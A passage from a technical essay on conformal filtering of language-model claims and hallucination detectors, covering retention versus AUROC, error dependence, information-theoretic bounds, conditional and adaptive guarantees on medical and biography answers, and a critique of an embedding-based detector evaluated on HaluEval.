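Less extreme differences also affect retention, even when the AUROC stays at 0.9 and both distributions are normal. If the scores of true claims are half as spread out as those of false claims, retention falls from 58% to 35%, because the false claims have a long upper tail. If the scores of true claims are twice as spread out, retention rises to 73%.

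A detector with a higher AUROC than another can still do worse at one end of the ROC curve. Ding and colleagues report both AUROC and the false positive rate at the threshold where 95% of positives pass, which describes one end of the curve. On grade-school mathematics problems answered by Qwen1.5-7B, their own detector had a slightly higher AUROC than an older method (0.745 against 0.737) but a worse false positive rate (81% against 73%). These figures are for whole answers rather than individual claims.

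*OpenHalDet* (2026) benchmarks 16 hallucination detectors mainly by AUROC, so its top detector may not keep the most text when used as a filter. Its scores also run in the opposite direction, with higher numbers for likely hallucinations. With f at 5.2%, a detector used as a claim filter would have to catch about 95% of false claims, and retention would be the share of true claims it left unflagged.

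Related fields already use better measures. *Stemma* (2026), which tests whether one language model derives from another, reports the area under the curve only up to a false positive rate of 5%, and the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Both measures cover false positive rates close to those at which a claim filter operates.

### What longer answers cost

If the answers have thirty claims and everything else is unchanged, an average answer has six false claims, f can be at most 1.75%, and a score with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 38% of true claims instead of 58%. The score separates true claims from false ones as well as before, but the threshold has to exceed the highest-scoring false claim in nine answers out of ten, and the highest of six scores tends to be higher than the highest of two. A random score still keeps about half a claim per answer, regardless of the answer's length.

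Real models also become less accurate as they write more. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on biographies of different lengths. An automatic checker looked up each claim on Wikipedia and then, if necessary, through Google. It found support for 94.5% of claims in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. The paper concludes that the model uses up its more reliable knowledge first and then has to add details it knows less reliably.

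In one of their experiments, the biographies had about 60 claims after the first sentence, and 91% of these were supported. This model is much more accurate than one with p = 0.8, but it still produces between five and six false claims per biography. With these values, f can be at most 1.9%, and filtering with a score whose AUROC is 0.9 keeps about 40% of true claims, hardly more than in the thirty-claim example.

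### When any score will do

The filter is also trivial at the other extreme. If at least about 98.95% of claims are true, ten-claim answers contain no false claims at least 90% of the time without any filtering. The limit on f is then 100%, so the filter deletes nothing, even with a random score. For thirty-claim answers, the threshold is about 99.65%.

GPT-4o came fairly close on topics other than people: in answers of about 100 words, 98.1% of claims were supported. If such answers had ten independent claims each, about 83% would be clean before filtering. The filter could let through 55% of the false claims, so a random score would keep 55% of the true ones, and a score with an AUROC of 0.9 would keep 97%. High retention can therefore result from the model making few mistakes, so it doesn't by itself show that the score is good. Judging the score requires knowing how many answers were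 clean before filtering, or comparing it with a random score on the same answers.

### Are errors independent?

The formula for f assumes that errors within an answer are independent of one another, and that scores are too. Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption about errors by marking each claim in biographies written by GPT-4o as supported or not, then calculating the correlation between marks. It was about 0.1 for consecutive claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

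They also made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by altering a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of claims were supported, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence, so one mistake rarely led to others.

The correlation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it can't show that some biographies contain far more errors than others. Min and colleagues found that they do when they compared biographies of well-known and obscure people. The automatic checker also agreed with human annotators on only 89% of claims, and random labelling mistakes would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one.

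Clustered errors alone change the result very little. The probability that at least one false claim survives is never more than the average number of false claims that survive, which is k(1 − p)f. With ten claims and p = 0.8, setting f to 5% therefore meets the 10% limit under any kind of dependence, so the 5.2% allowed under independence is almost the worst case. If one answer in five is entirely false, the others are entirely true, and the scores remain independent, f can rise only to 6.7%.

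The difference is much bigger if the scores cluster as well. Suppose the ten claims in a bad answer always pass or fail together. Then f can be 50%, because letting through half of the bad answers leaves errors in 10% of all answers. Such a filter accepts or rejects whole answers, and with an AUROC of 0.9 it would keep more than 96% of true claims. Real scores probably lie in between, since a model's low confidence about a person is likely to extend to many of the details.

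A claim's position also carries some information about whether it is true. In the biographies that GPT-4o wrote without interference, 97% of claims in the first sentence were supported, 92% in the second, and 91% across everything after the first. The ordinal score that Mohri and Hashimoto used as a baseline is therefore slightly better than random on text like this.

### What information theory proves

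Researchers have proved related results for ordinary conformal prediction, where the output is a set of labels and a poor score makes the set large. They measure uncertainty by the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains after seeing the input X. It is zero if the input determines the label, and log m if m labels remain equally likely.

Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, noticed that a conformal set does the same job as list decoding in communication theory. A list decoder receives a noisy message and returns several candidates for the original, and it fails if the original isn't among them. This let them adapt Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of error to remaining uncertainty. For M possible labels, a large calibration set and an average set size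 S, one version is

H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α log M − (1 − α) log(1 − α) + (1 − α) log S,

where h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) and α is below 0.5. Read from right to left, this is a minimum set size. If much uncertainty remains, the sets must be large, whatever score the procedure uses.

Suppose there are 100 labels, the input narrows them to 20 equally likely ones, and α = 0.1. The inequality then requires an average set size of at least 10.5. This bound is correct but loose, because 90% coverage needs at least 18 of the 20 labels.

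If the procedure uses only a model's output instead of the full input, the same bound holds with the uncertainty that remains once that output is known. This is the closest counterpart to a poor claim score, because the procedure can't use information lost from the output to make the sets smaller.

Correia and colleagues also measured how extra information affects set size, using images from 100 classes and a coverage target of 99%. With the image alone, the sets from one standard score averaged 19.7 labels. When the procedure also used each image's broader category, one of 20, the average fell to 10.3.

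By this inequality, small sets at a known error rate show that little uncertainty remains, but large sets don't show that much remains, because they could come from either a hard problem or a bad score. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses the inequality to argue that smaller sets at a similar error rate are a sign of a better score, and it presents this argument as an interpretation, not a proof.

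A later result is closer to the problem of long answers. In *Fundamental bounds on efficiency-confidence trade-off for transductive conformal prediction*, Behboodi, Correia and colleagues (2025) studied guarantees that n labels are all correct at once. They proved that the number of label combinations in the prediction set must grow at least roughly as fast as e^(nH(Y|X)). If it grows more slowly, the probability of coverage falls to zero as n increases. They also acknowledge that the 2024 bound wasn't tight, and show that a method with access to the true probabilities could nearly reach the new one.

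For ten claims that are each 80% likely to be true, with no other information, the formula gives about 150 of the 1,024 possible true/false patterns. An exact count shows that 90% coverage takes 226 patterns. These include every pattern with up to three false claims, so no claim is true in all of them. A filter that can keep only claims that are true in all 226 patterns therefore returns an empty answer.

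In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) studied how much smaller prediction sets become when a model receives an extra piece of information, and proved bounds in both directions. For each λ between 0 and 1, they define a penalty equal to the size of the set, plus 1/λ if the set misses the right label. The best set under this penalty contains every label whose probability is at least λ. The value of the new information at λ is how much it reduces the lowest achievable average penalty.

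They found that the reduction in set size lies between the values at two thresholds, one calibrated without the new information and one calibrated with it. This holds up to terms for the model's errors and the limited calibration data. Shannon mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the average of these values over all λ. It therefore shares AUROC's weakness of averaging over every threshold when the procedure uses only a small range.

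In one synthetic example by Zhang and Bates, two pieces of information had almost the same mutual information with the label, but one shrank the prediction sets more at coverage levels above 60% and the other shrank them more at lower levels. In another synthetic test, with 40 labels and 90% coverage, choosing inputs by how much they shrank the sets gave an average set size of 2.24, while choosing them by mutual information gave 2.45.

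None of these theorems directly shows how many claims a filter keeps. They are about the number of labels in a set, but the set for a filtered answer contains every statement that entails the answer, and the size of that set doesn't show how many claims are left in the answer.

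## Medical answers and biographies: weaker promises and better scores

Cherian and colleagues see two problems with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. Its guarantee is marginal, so filtered answers about little-known subjects can contain errors much more often than the stated level suggests. Claim scores are also only weakly correlated with the truth, so the filter deletes a lot of true and useful text. Fixing the first problem tends to worsen the second, because limiting errors on obscure topics requires deleting even more text there. Cherian and colleagues weaken the guarantee where a strong one would leave too little text, and they train better scores.

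Their example is the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo replied that the vaccine is for adults aged 50 and older, that it takes two doses two to six months apart, that people need it once in a lifetime, and that it is best to ask a healthcare provider. One version filtered this answer with the frequency score, which is based on whether a claim recurs when the model answers again. With a stated probability of 90% that the remaining text contains no false claim, it deleted nearly all of the answer. The new method kept nearly all of it, but with a stated probability of only 63%. The two versions use different scores and different error levels, so the example doesn't show how much each change contributed.

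### A threshold that depends on the prompt

The original filter applies one threshold to every prompt. To vary it, Cherian and colleagues build on a method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, which begins with a different way of computing a quantile. Let S be the score of a calibration answer, meaning the score of its highest-scoring false claim, and let θ be a candidate threshold. The pinball loss is

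ℓ(S, θ) = (1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the threshold θ is below an answer's score and 0.1 per unit when it is above. Raising θ slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for every score above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for every score below it. These changes balance when nine times as many scores lie below θ as above it, so the θ with the lowest total loss is the 90% quantile, which sorting the scores would also give.

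Written this way, the threshold can become a function of the prompt and the response:

g(X) = β₁Φ₁(X) + … + β_dΦ_d(X).

The Φs are features that the user picks in advance, such as the topic or the length of the prompt, and a quantile regression finds the βs with the lowest total pinball loss. With a single constant feature, this is the original filter. In an invented example with more features, the threshold might be 0.60 for everyone, plus 0.25 for obscure people and minus 0.05 for athletes. The filter would then keep a claim about an obscure athlete only if it scored at least 0.80.

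The regression must also include the new answer, whose S is still unknown. The procedure tries different values of S, refits the regression for each, and uses as its cutoff the largest value that doesn't exceed the fitted threshold. Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids refitting for every possible value.

The guarantee comes from the condition for a minimum. If the βs are optimal, changing g slightly in the direction of any feature leaves the total loss unchanged. Ignoring answers whose scores fall exactly on the threshold, differentiating the loss gives

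Σ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0

for every f that is a weighted sum of the features. The sum runs over the n calibration answers and the new one, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the threshold is high enough for answer i. Suppose f is 1 for obscure people and 0 for everyone else. Then the equation holds only if the threshold is high enough for exactly a share 1 − α of the answers about obscure people. The regression treats the new answer like all the others, so by exchangeability a new answer about an obscure person has the same chance of being free of false claims.

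The same argument applies to athletes, even though the two groups overlap. It doesn't apply to obscure athletes as a separate group unless the user adds a feature for them. If no groups overlap, calibrating separately within each group is enough. The regression is useful when groups overlap or when a feature is continuous, such as the number of people who view a Wikipedia page.

If the filter uses a continuous feature such as prompt length, the error rate also stays at α in a population where each prompt's share is weighted by its length, so that long prompts are more common. This guarantee covers only changes in the mix of prompts that a weighted sum of the filter's features can describe.

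The answers that fall exactly on the threshold make the filter somewhat too cautious. Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage within a group can exceed 1 − α by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population. With five groups, 2,354 calibration answers and a group that makes up 2% of prompts, this limit is 11 percentage points, so at α = 0.1 the group's coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. Cherian and colleagues remove the excess by randomizing the threshold. Coverage in each group is then exactly 1 − α, but two runs on the same answer may delete different claims.

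### Why no filter can cover every prompt

Ideally, the guarantee would hold separately for every prompt. Vovk's impossibility result rules this out, and the proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* is short enough to adapt to claim filters.

Suppose that, for each individual prompt and under any data distribution, a filter has at least a 90% chance of returning an answer with no false claims. For any prompt and answer, we can construct a second distribution that is identical except that one case in a million is that pair, with every claim in the answer false. The pair has a positive probability under the second distribution, so the guarantee applies to it, and the filter can meet the guarantee only by deleting the entire answer at least 90% of the time.

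A calibration set of 1,000 cases from the second world has only about a 0.1% chance of including the planted case. If it doesn't include that case, it is indistinguishable from a set drawn from the original world. The filter must therefore delete the answer to x at least 89.9% of the time in the original world too, and this figure approaches 90% as the planted case becomes rarer. Since x could be any prompt, the same is true of every answer. A rule that ignores the data, deletes nine answers in ten at random and leaves the rest unchanged would satisfy the guarantee equally well.

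The proof assumes that each exact prompt has zero probability. Real prompts are strings of text with positive probability, but almost the same argument works for any prompt too rare to appear in the calibration set. The theorem also covers every distribution without repeated prompts, not just the worst cases, so a filter with this guarantee is uninformative even where the model rarely makes mistakes.

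The argument doesn't apply to named groups of reasonable size, because the calibration data includes examples of them. But the same problem returns as the groups get finer. Once the regression has more features than calibration answers, it can fit any score for the new answer exactly, so the cutoff is infinite and the filter deletes everything. Even a moderate number of features can make the method more conservative. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method by Gibbs and colleagues produced prediction sets significantly larger than optimal, partly because of its stronger guarantee.

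### Letting the error level vary

Conditional coverage deals with the complaint about little-known subjects, but the filter still deletes too much. Cherian and colleagues therefore let the error level depend on the prompt as well. A level function α(X) sets the allowed error for each answer, and the pinball loss for that answer uses α(X) in place of a fixed α. Their Theorem 3.2 then states that

E[f(X) · (1{the filtered answer is clean} − (1 − α(X)))] = 0

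for every f in the chosen class. The filter reports 1 − α(X) to the reader along with the text. The introduction to their paper previews this result with α printed where 1 − α should be.

The meaning of the reported probability depends on the choice of features. If the only feature is a constant, the theorem guarantees only that the average reported probability matches the average rate of clean answers. A filter could meet this guarantee while reporting 90% for its worst answers and 50% for its best. Cherian and colleagues produced a similar failure in a synthetic test, where the claimed coverage was uncorrelated with the true coverage until they added α(X) as a feature.

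For the language model experiments, they added features that indicate which band α(X) falls in. Among answers with a reported probability between 60% and 65%, for example, the share that is clean then equals the average reported probability. This makes the probability calibrated, as a weather forecast is if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

The level function has to come from separate data. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues ran the filter at 50 error levels on one set of answers. For each answer in another set, they found the smallest level at and above which the filter always kept at least 70% of the claims. They then fitted a regression for the 85th percentile of these levels, so that the chosen level would be high enough for about 85% of prompts, and limited the results to between 0.1 and 0.5.

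The filter therefore aims to keep 70% of the claims but doesn't guarantee it. When a prompt would need an error level above 0.5 to reach that target, the filter reports a probability of 50% and keeps less than 70% of the claims. The cutoffs also limit the reported probability to between 50% and 90%, however bad or good the answer is.

With this method, a weak score leads to a low probability instead of a short answer. A simple calculation shows this using the earlier model of ten-claim answers with normally distributed scores, in which 11% of answers are clean without filtering. The table shows the share of answers that are clean when the filter keeps 70% of all claims.

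| AUROC of the claim score | Clean answers when 70% of claims survive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 68% |
| 0.95 | 82% |
| 0.99 | 97% |

If the score were random, the accurate figure to report for the filter would be 22%. Under these assumptions, keeping 70% of the text while guaranteeing 90% would require a score with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99.

### Training the score through the threshold

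The remaining method, conditional boosting, improves the score. It gives each claim a weighted sum of several existing scores, and looks for the weights that let the filter keep the most claims on held-out answers. The usual way to find such weights is gradient descent, which changes them in small steps in whichever direction improves the result. That is difficult here because each claim is either kept or deleted, so the number of kept claims changes in jumps, and because the threshold moves whenever the weights change.

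Cherian and colleagues replace the jumps with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as a claim's score passes the threshold. To handle the moving threshold, they use a property of quantile regression. The best fit with d features passes exactly through d of the calibration scores, and those scores determine the βs. A small change in the weights normally doesn't change which answers those scores come from, so they can write the threshold as a fixed combination of the d scores and differentiate it.

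With a constant threshold, d is 1, and the threshold equals the score of one false claim in one calibration answer. If putting more weight on self-evaluation raises that claim's score by 0.02, the threshold also rises by 0.02. The change helps if more of the other claims move above the threshold than drop below it. This kind of training concentrates on the false claims that set the threshold, whereas training for a high AUROC would also reward separating true claims from false ones far below it.

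The training includes the regression features because improving average retention can worsen coverage for particular groups. Cherian and colleagues showed this on synthetic data in which the noise grew steeply with one feature. An earlier procedure by David Stutz and others, which differentiates through a single threshold, sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals but had extremely poor coverage where the noise was high. Conditional boosting kept coverage close to the target throughout.

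The objective counts all surviving claims equally, whether true or false, informative or trivial. At a strict error level, few false claims can survive, so counting them matters little. At looser levels, some of the gain could come from keeping more false claims.

### The medical questions

The medical experiment used MedLFQA, a collection of consumer health questions from four older datasets, with some prompts unrelated to health removed. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered each question, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. Each question came with a reference answer, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether the reference supported each claim.

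Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 answers to train the score and the level function. They divided the rest at random into 2,354 calibration and 500 test answers, and repeated the split 100 times. The features were the lengths of the prompt and response, the mean and spread of the frequency scores within the answer, and the dataset the question came from.

Boosting combined four scores. Three were the frequency, self-evaluation and ordinal scores from Mohri and Hashimoto's work. The fourth, which Cherian and colleagues call the log-probability score, is the probability the model gives to its answer when asked to mark each claim T or F. As mentioned earlier, this trained combination kept 39% of all claims, compared with 24% for the frequency score alone, so even the better filter deleted about three in five.

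Part of this gain could come from using four scores instead of one. But in a separate comparison that started from an equally weighted combination of scores, training the weights still raised retention substantially, so the weights also made a difference.

On most questions in every dataset, the filter with adaptive levels met its target of keeping 70% of the claims. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and in each five-point band they approximately matched the share of test answers that were clean, as the theorem predicts when the calibration and test answers come from the same pool. Adding boosting to adaptive levels raised the reported probabilities and left retention about the same.

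The appendix compares the four scores when each is used alone with adaptive levels. The log-probability and frequency scores appeared to give the highest reported probabilities. But the log-probability score also kept markedly fewer claims, and deleting more text makes a high probability easier to reach, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two is better. The frequency score takes more computation because it requires extra answers.

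The results also depend on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which graded its own answers against a reference. Some references were also written by language models. In K-QA, one of the datasets, physicians wrote the reference for only 201 of the 1,077 questions. A correct claim that the reference leaves out counts as unsupported. If that claim has a high score, it raises the threshold just as a real error would, so some text may have been deleted because the references were incomplete. If GPT-3.5-Turbo makes the same error as the reference, the false claim is labeled "true" and the guarantee doesn't protect against it.

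### The biographies

For the second experiment, Cherian and colleagues sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for a short biography of each person. Labelling this many biographies by hand would have been expensive, so they again used a language model, this time with a variant of the *FActScore* procedure that retrieves relevant Wikipedia passages and checks whether they support each claim. To keep the labels consistent, they also included the model's earlier labels from the same biography in the prompt, so one wrong label could influence later ones.

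The scores tracked the truth less well on biographies than on medical questions. With a guarantee of no false claims, the adaptive filter rarely reported a probability above 50%. Cherian and colleagues therefore changed the guarantee in their main experiment to allow up to three false claims. Calibration works as before, except that each answer contributes the score of its fourth-highest-scoring false claim, because the threshold only has to exclude that claim.

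In the earlier thirty-claim example, with 80% of claims true and α = 0.1, a filter that allows no errors can let through 1.75% of the false claims, while one that allows three can let through about 30%. With a score whose AUROC is 0.7, allowing three errors would raise retention of true claims from 9% to 58%, but the filtered answers would contain 1.8 false claims on average. Cherian and colleagues suggest that such a guarantee suits tasks where errors do little harm, such as asking for ten holiday ideas. It seems less suited to biographies, because readers tend to treat their details as facts.

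The biographies also show that a marginal guarantee can fail badly on obscure subjects. Cherian and colleagues grouped the people by how many views their Wikipedia pages had in January 2023. They calibrated both kinds of filter on 5,890 biographies, tested them on 2,500, and repeated this 200 times. They counted an error when a filtered biography still had more than three false claims, and set a target error rate of 10%.

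| Page views in the month | Share of biographies |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more | 8.7% |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 30.9% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 39.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 19.3% |
| Under 100 | 1.5% |

With a single threshold, the error rate met the target on average, but answers about less popular people failed substantially more often. The conditional filter kept the error rate close to 10% in all five groups by retaining more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. If every filtered biography in the smallest group failed, the overall error rate would rise by at most 1.5 percentage points.

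For biographies filtered at a fixed level, the conditional filter set its threshold using a cubic curve in page views, rather than a separate feature for each of the five groups. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee exactly 10% in each group, and the even coverage is partly evidence that a smooth curve fitted these data well.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, ran a harder test with overlapping groups. They used two smaller models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, to generate biographies of 8,541 people, and defined 77 groups from single Wikidata attributes and pairs of them. Filters with a single guarantee had almost no error in overall coverage, but their coverage error within groups averaged as much as 10 percentage points.

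They tried two corrections. One added the groups to a quantile regression, and the other repeatedly found the group with the worst coverage and recalibrated its threshold. Both reduced the errors within groups for every model and score they tested, but by less than when they applied similar corrections to the confidence scores of individual claims. They suggest this may be because the filter had less calibration data, since a whole biography counts as one example.

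Adaptive levels worked much the same way on the biographies as on the medical answers. The target was to keep 80% of the claims with at most three errors, and the reported probabilities again matched the observed rates. Boosting also helped, even without frequency, when it combined only the three scores that take less computation. In the appendix's comparison of individual scores on biographies, log-probability and frequency again seem to support the strongest guarantees.

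### Whether 63% is enough

Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that if claim scores are only weakly correlated with factuality, the output will come with a "vacuous nominal guarantee". An adaptive filter makes this failure easier to notice than a fixed one does, because the reader gets most of the text with a probability low enough to serve as a warning, rather than an empty answer. The 50% cutoff weakens the warning, because an answer for which only 20% is justified at the target retention is instead labeled 50% and loses more text.

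For a patient asking about the shingles vaccine, the 63% label means that about 37% of answers with similar labels still contain at least one claim that the reference doesn't support. The patient doesn't know which claim that might be, and it could be a harmless detail missing from the reference or the gap between doses. Liu and Wu consider guarantees below about 80% often too weak to be useful, and 80% seems a reasonable minimum for medical advice. A 63% label is a reason to check with a pharmacist, but it doesn't justify acting on the answer alone.

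The probability is more useful to whoever runs the system. A health service could show only the answers that reach 80% and send the other questions to a nurse. The guarantee would still hold for the answers it showed, provided the regression has a feature for each band of probabilities, because those answers are several of these bands combined. A fixed level doesn't allow this kind of sorting, because every answer has the same label.

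Another weaker guarantee limits the share of surviving claims that are false. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Conformal Policy Control* on Cherian and colleagues' medical answers. As with Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee on the fraction of correct claims, a stricter threshold doesn't always lower the share of false claims. The procedure starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it until the average share of false claims on the calibration set, with a small correction, would exceed the limit. Over 25 random splits, the share stayed at or below the limit, and the procedure kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives they tried. A 10% limit is much easier to meet than a 90% chance of no errors, because it allows one false claim in every ten-claim answer.

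None of these guarantees depends on how much harm an error would do. In the medical experiment, the allowed error level rises when the model is likely to be wrong, so the questions it handles worst get the weakest guarantees, whether they concern skin cream or insulin. Cherian and colleagues mention that one could instead set a stricter level for high-stakes prompts, but with the same scores, the filter would then have to delete more claims from the answers to those prompts.

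## Embedding scores: a detector that flags every answer

Conformal calibration can also set the threshold of a hallucination detector, which flags whole answers instead of deleting claims. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tests this on retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from retrieved documents. Answers that the documents support are called faithful, and the rest are hallucinations. Sinha set an embedding-based detector to catch about 95% of hallucinations. On HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, it also flagged every faithful answer, and Sinha concluded that the limitation is "fundamental to embedding-based detection".

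### Three scores and one threshold

An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar wording and topics get similar numbers. Sinha's detector averages three scores, each meant to be higher for a hallucination:

- Embedding distance measures how far the answer's embedding lies from that of the closest sentence in the source.
- The entailment score is one minus the probability, as estimated by a DeBERTa language model, that the source entails the answer.
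- Token overlap is the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the source.

Calibration uses only hallucinated answers. It sorts their n scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. The detector flags every new answer that scores at or above the threshold. By the usual rank argument, a new hallucinated answer scores below the threshold with probability at most α. Sinha calibrated on 629 hallucinated answers from HaluEval with α = 0.05, so k is 31.

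The detector is guaranteed to flag at least 95% of hallucinated answers on average. The guarantee doesn't limit the false positive rate, which here is the share of faithful answers flagged by mistake. It also doesn't mean that 95% of the answers that pass are faithful.

### The missing yardstick

Sinha gives no baseline for the false positive rates, but a random score provides one. Its ROC curve is the diagonal, so a threshold that flags 95% of hallucinated answers also flags 95% of faithful ones.

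| Test set | Where the false answers came from | Faithful answers flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wrong answers swapped in from other documents | 0% | about 95% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% | about 95% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models | 88% | about 95% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 50% | about 95% |

On HaluEval, the detector did slightly worse than chance. It flagged 94.5% of the hallucinated answers but also all the faithful ones, so every answer it didn't flag was a hallucination. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate starts at 99%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

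The RAGTruth result is slightly better than chance, but it comes from only 65 faithful test answers, and its confidence interval (77.2% to 94.5%) barely excludes 95%.

The 50% on WikiBio is better than chance. Suppose that one answer in ten is a hallucination. Out of 1,000 answers, a random score that flags 95% would let through 50, five of them hallucinated, which is still one in ten. At the WikiBio rates, 455 answers would pass, and only about 1% of them would be hallucinated. The 50% is very uncertain, because 92% of the WikiBio passages contain hallucinations and few faithful ones are left to test. If the test set had only eight faithful passages and the score flagged four, the interval would run from 16% to 84%, which is still below the 95% expected by chance.

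### Stronger scores and a language model as judge

Sinha also tried a larger embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and cross-encoders, which read two texts together instead of embedding each separately. Both failed in the same way. Learning the best weights for the three scores raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.83 but left the false positive rate on HaluEval at 100%. An ensemble of entailment models flagged 57% of faithful answers. This is well below the rate expected by chance and much better than Sinha's conclusion would suggest.

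For comparison, Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 200 HaluEval answers with their source documents and had it label each answer with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination". It flagged only 7% of the faithful answers, with an interval from 3.4% to 13.7%, but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Because the model gives only a one-word label, there is no threshold to lower so that it catches 95% of them.

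Comparing 7% with 100% is therefore unfair to the embeddings. Sinha's first version includes a better comparison, in which the embedding-based detector flagged about 78% of faithful answers at about the judge's detection rate. Random flagging would give 67%, so the judge is clearly better, and the embedding-based detector is again worse than random. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* supports the judge's advantage with a much larger comparison across four datasets and 37 language models. Many detection metrics often disagreed with human judgements, and evaluation by language models, particularly GPT-4, gave the best overall results.

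The judge's weakness is harder to see in the revised version, dated 18 December 2025, which lists the 7% in a column for 95% coverage and gives the judge an F1 score of 0.91. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations) and recall (the share of hallucinations flagged). With a recall of 67%, F1 can't exceed 0.80. The judge's cost per thousand answers also differs, at about $0.10 in the first version and $15 in the second. Sinha is the only author, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two versions.

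### Does the score run backwards?

In Sinha's results on HaluEval, the detector does worse than chance at more than one threshold. At one of them, it caught 80.6% of hallucinations but also flagged 90.2% of faithful answers. A detector with no information should flag both at about the same rate. One possible cause is that the score was used in the wrong direction.

Both versions of the paper are inconsistent about whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. The first version describes the score as reversed on WikiBio, although the mean scores it reports are higher for hallucinated answers there too. The revised version defines the combined score so that high values are suspicious, but its written rule flags answers that score at or below a high quantile of the hallucinated answers' scores. That rule is correct for a raw entailment probability, where low values are suspicious, but backwards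 for the combined score. With the rule backwards, even a perfect score would catch 95% of hallucinations and flag every faithful answer, which is almost exactly the HaluEval result. The same mistake can't explain the 0% on swapped answers, so the code may well differ from the text, and someone would have to rerun it to find out.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. An ROC curve with a false positive rate of 78% at 67% detection and 100% at 94.5% detection has an area of at most 0.73, but the revised version reports an AUROC of 0.81 for the averaged score on HaluEval.

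Sinha offers a different explanation, based on the entailment model. The model's mean entailment probability was 0.933 for faithful answers and 0.415 for hallucinated ones, but some hallucinations scored almost 1. Catching 95% of hallucinations therefore required a threshold of about 0.999, which almost no faithful answer reached. This is a sound explanation of how a few convincing errors can make a detector with a good AUROC unusable.

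It also shows that the entailment score is informative. Its standard deviation was 0.201 for faithful answers and 0.461 for hallucinated ones. For probabilities between 0 and 1, these figures imply that a threshold of 0.5 would catch at least 52% of hallucinations and flag at most about 11% of faithful answers. GPT-4o-mini's rates weren't far from these, at 67% and 7%.

### How HaluEval got its false answers

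Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *HaluEval* that most of the benchmark was deliberately fabricated. For each question, they gave ChatGPT a source passage and the right answer, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt listed ways to go wrong, such as misunderstanding the question or contradicting the passage. ChatGPT wrote two false answers, each from a different style of prompt, and then picked the more plausible one. Sinha nevertheless calls the HaluEval errors "real" hallucinations, in contrast to the synthetic ones made by swapping answers.

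This process produced 30,000 false samples, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarization. HaluEval also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to general queries. Human labellers checked these replies for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content and found hallucinations in 19.5%. These hallucinations are the benchmark's only natural errors, but the replies don't come with the source documents that Sinha's scores need. Sinha doesn't specify which part of HaluEval the experiments used.

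In the question-answering part, the false answers can usually be identified by their length. Li, Cheng and colleagues told ChatGPT to add no more than about five words to the right answer, but *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the false answers averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Flagging every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore catch about 95% of the false answers and flag about 10% of the right ones, without reading either the answer or the source.

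Length might also explain how a score could do worse than chance. Many right answers are fragments, such as "Conservative" in reply to a question about a politician's party. An entailment model trained on full sentences may never assign a fragment a probability of 99.9%, but sometimes assign one that high to a fluent false sentence. This is a guess, but rewriting the right answers as full sentences could test it.

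Other researchers have separated HaluEval's hallucinations from its right answers much more successfully. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) trained a classifier on entailment scores, word overlap and length. On question answering, it caught 97.4% of hallucinations, and its precision of 98.4% implies that it flagged about 1.6% of right answers. On summaries, it caught 85% of hallucinations and flagged about 34% of the accurate ones. It therefore matters a great deal which part of HaluEval Sinha used.

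Sinha's 57% comes from an untrained ensemble "in the style of" HALT-RAG, so it isn't a result for the published method. The same applies to Sinha's version of ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's internal signals. Sinha's version computes a ratio of attention weights, whereas the original separates the influence of the retrieved text from that of the model's own knowledge, as Wang (2025) explains in *SEReDeEP*.

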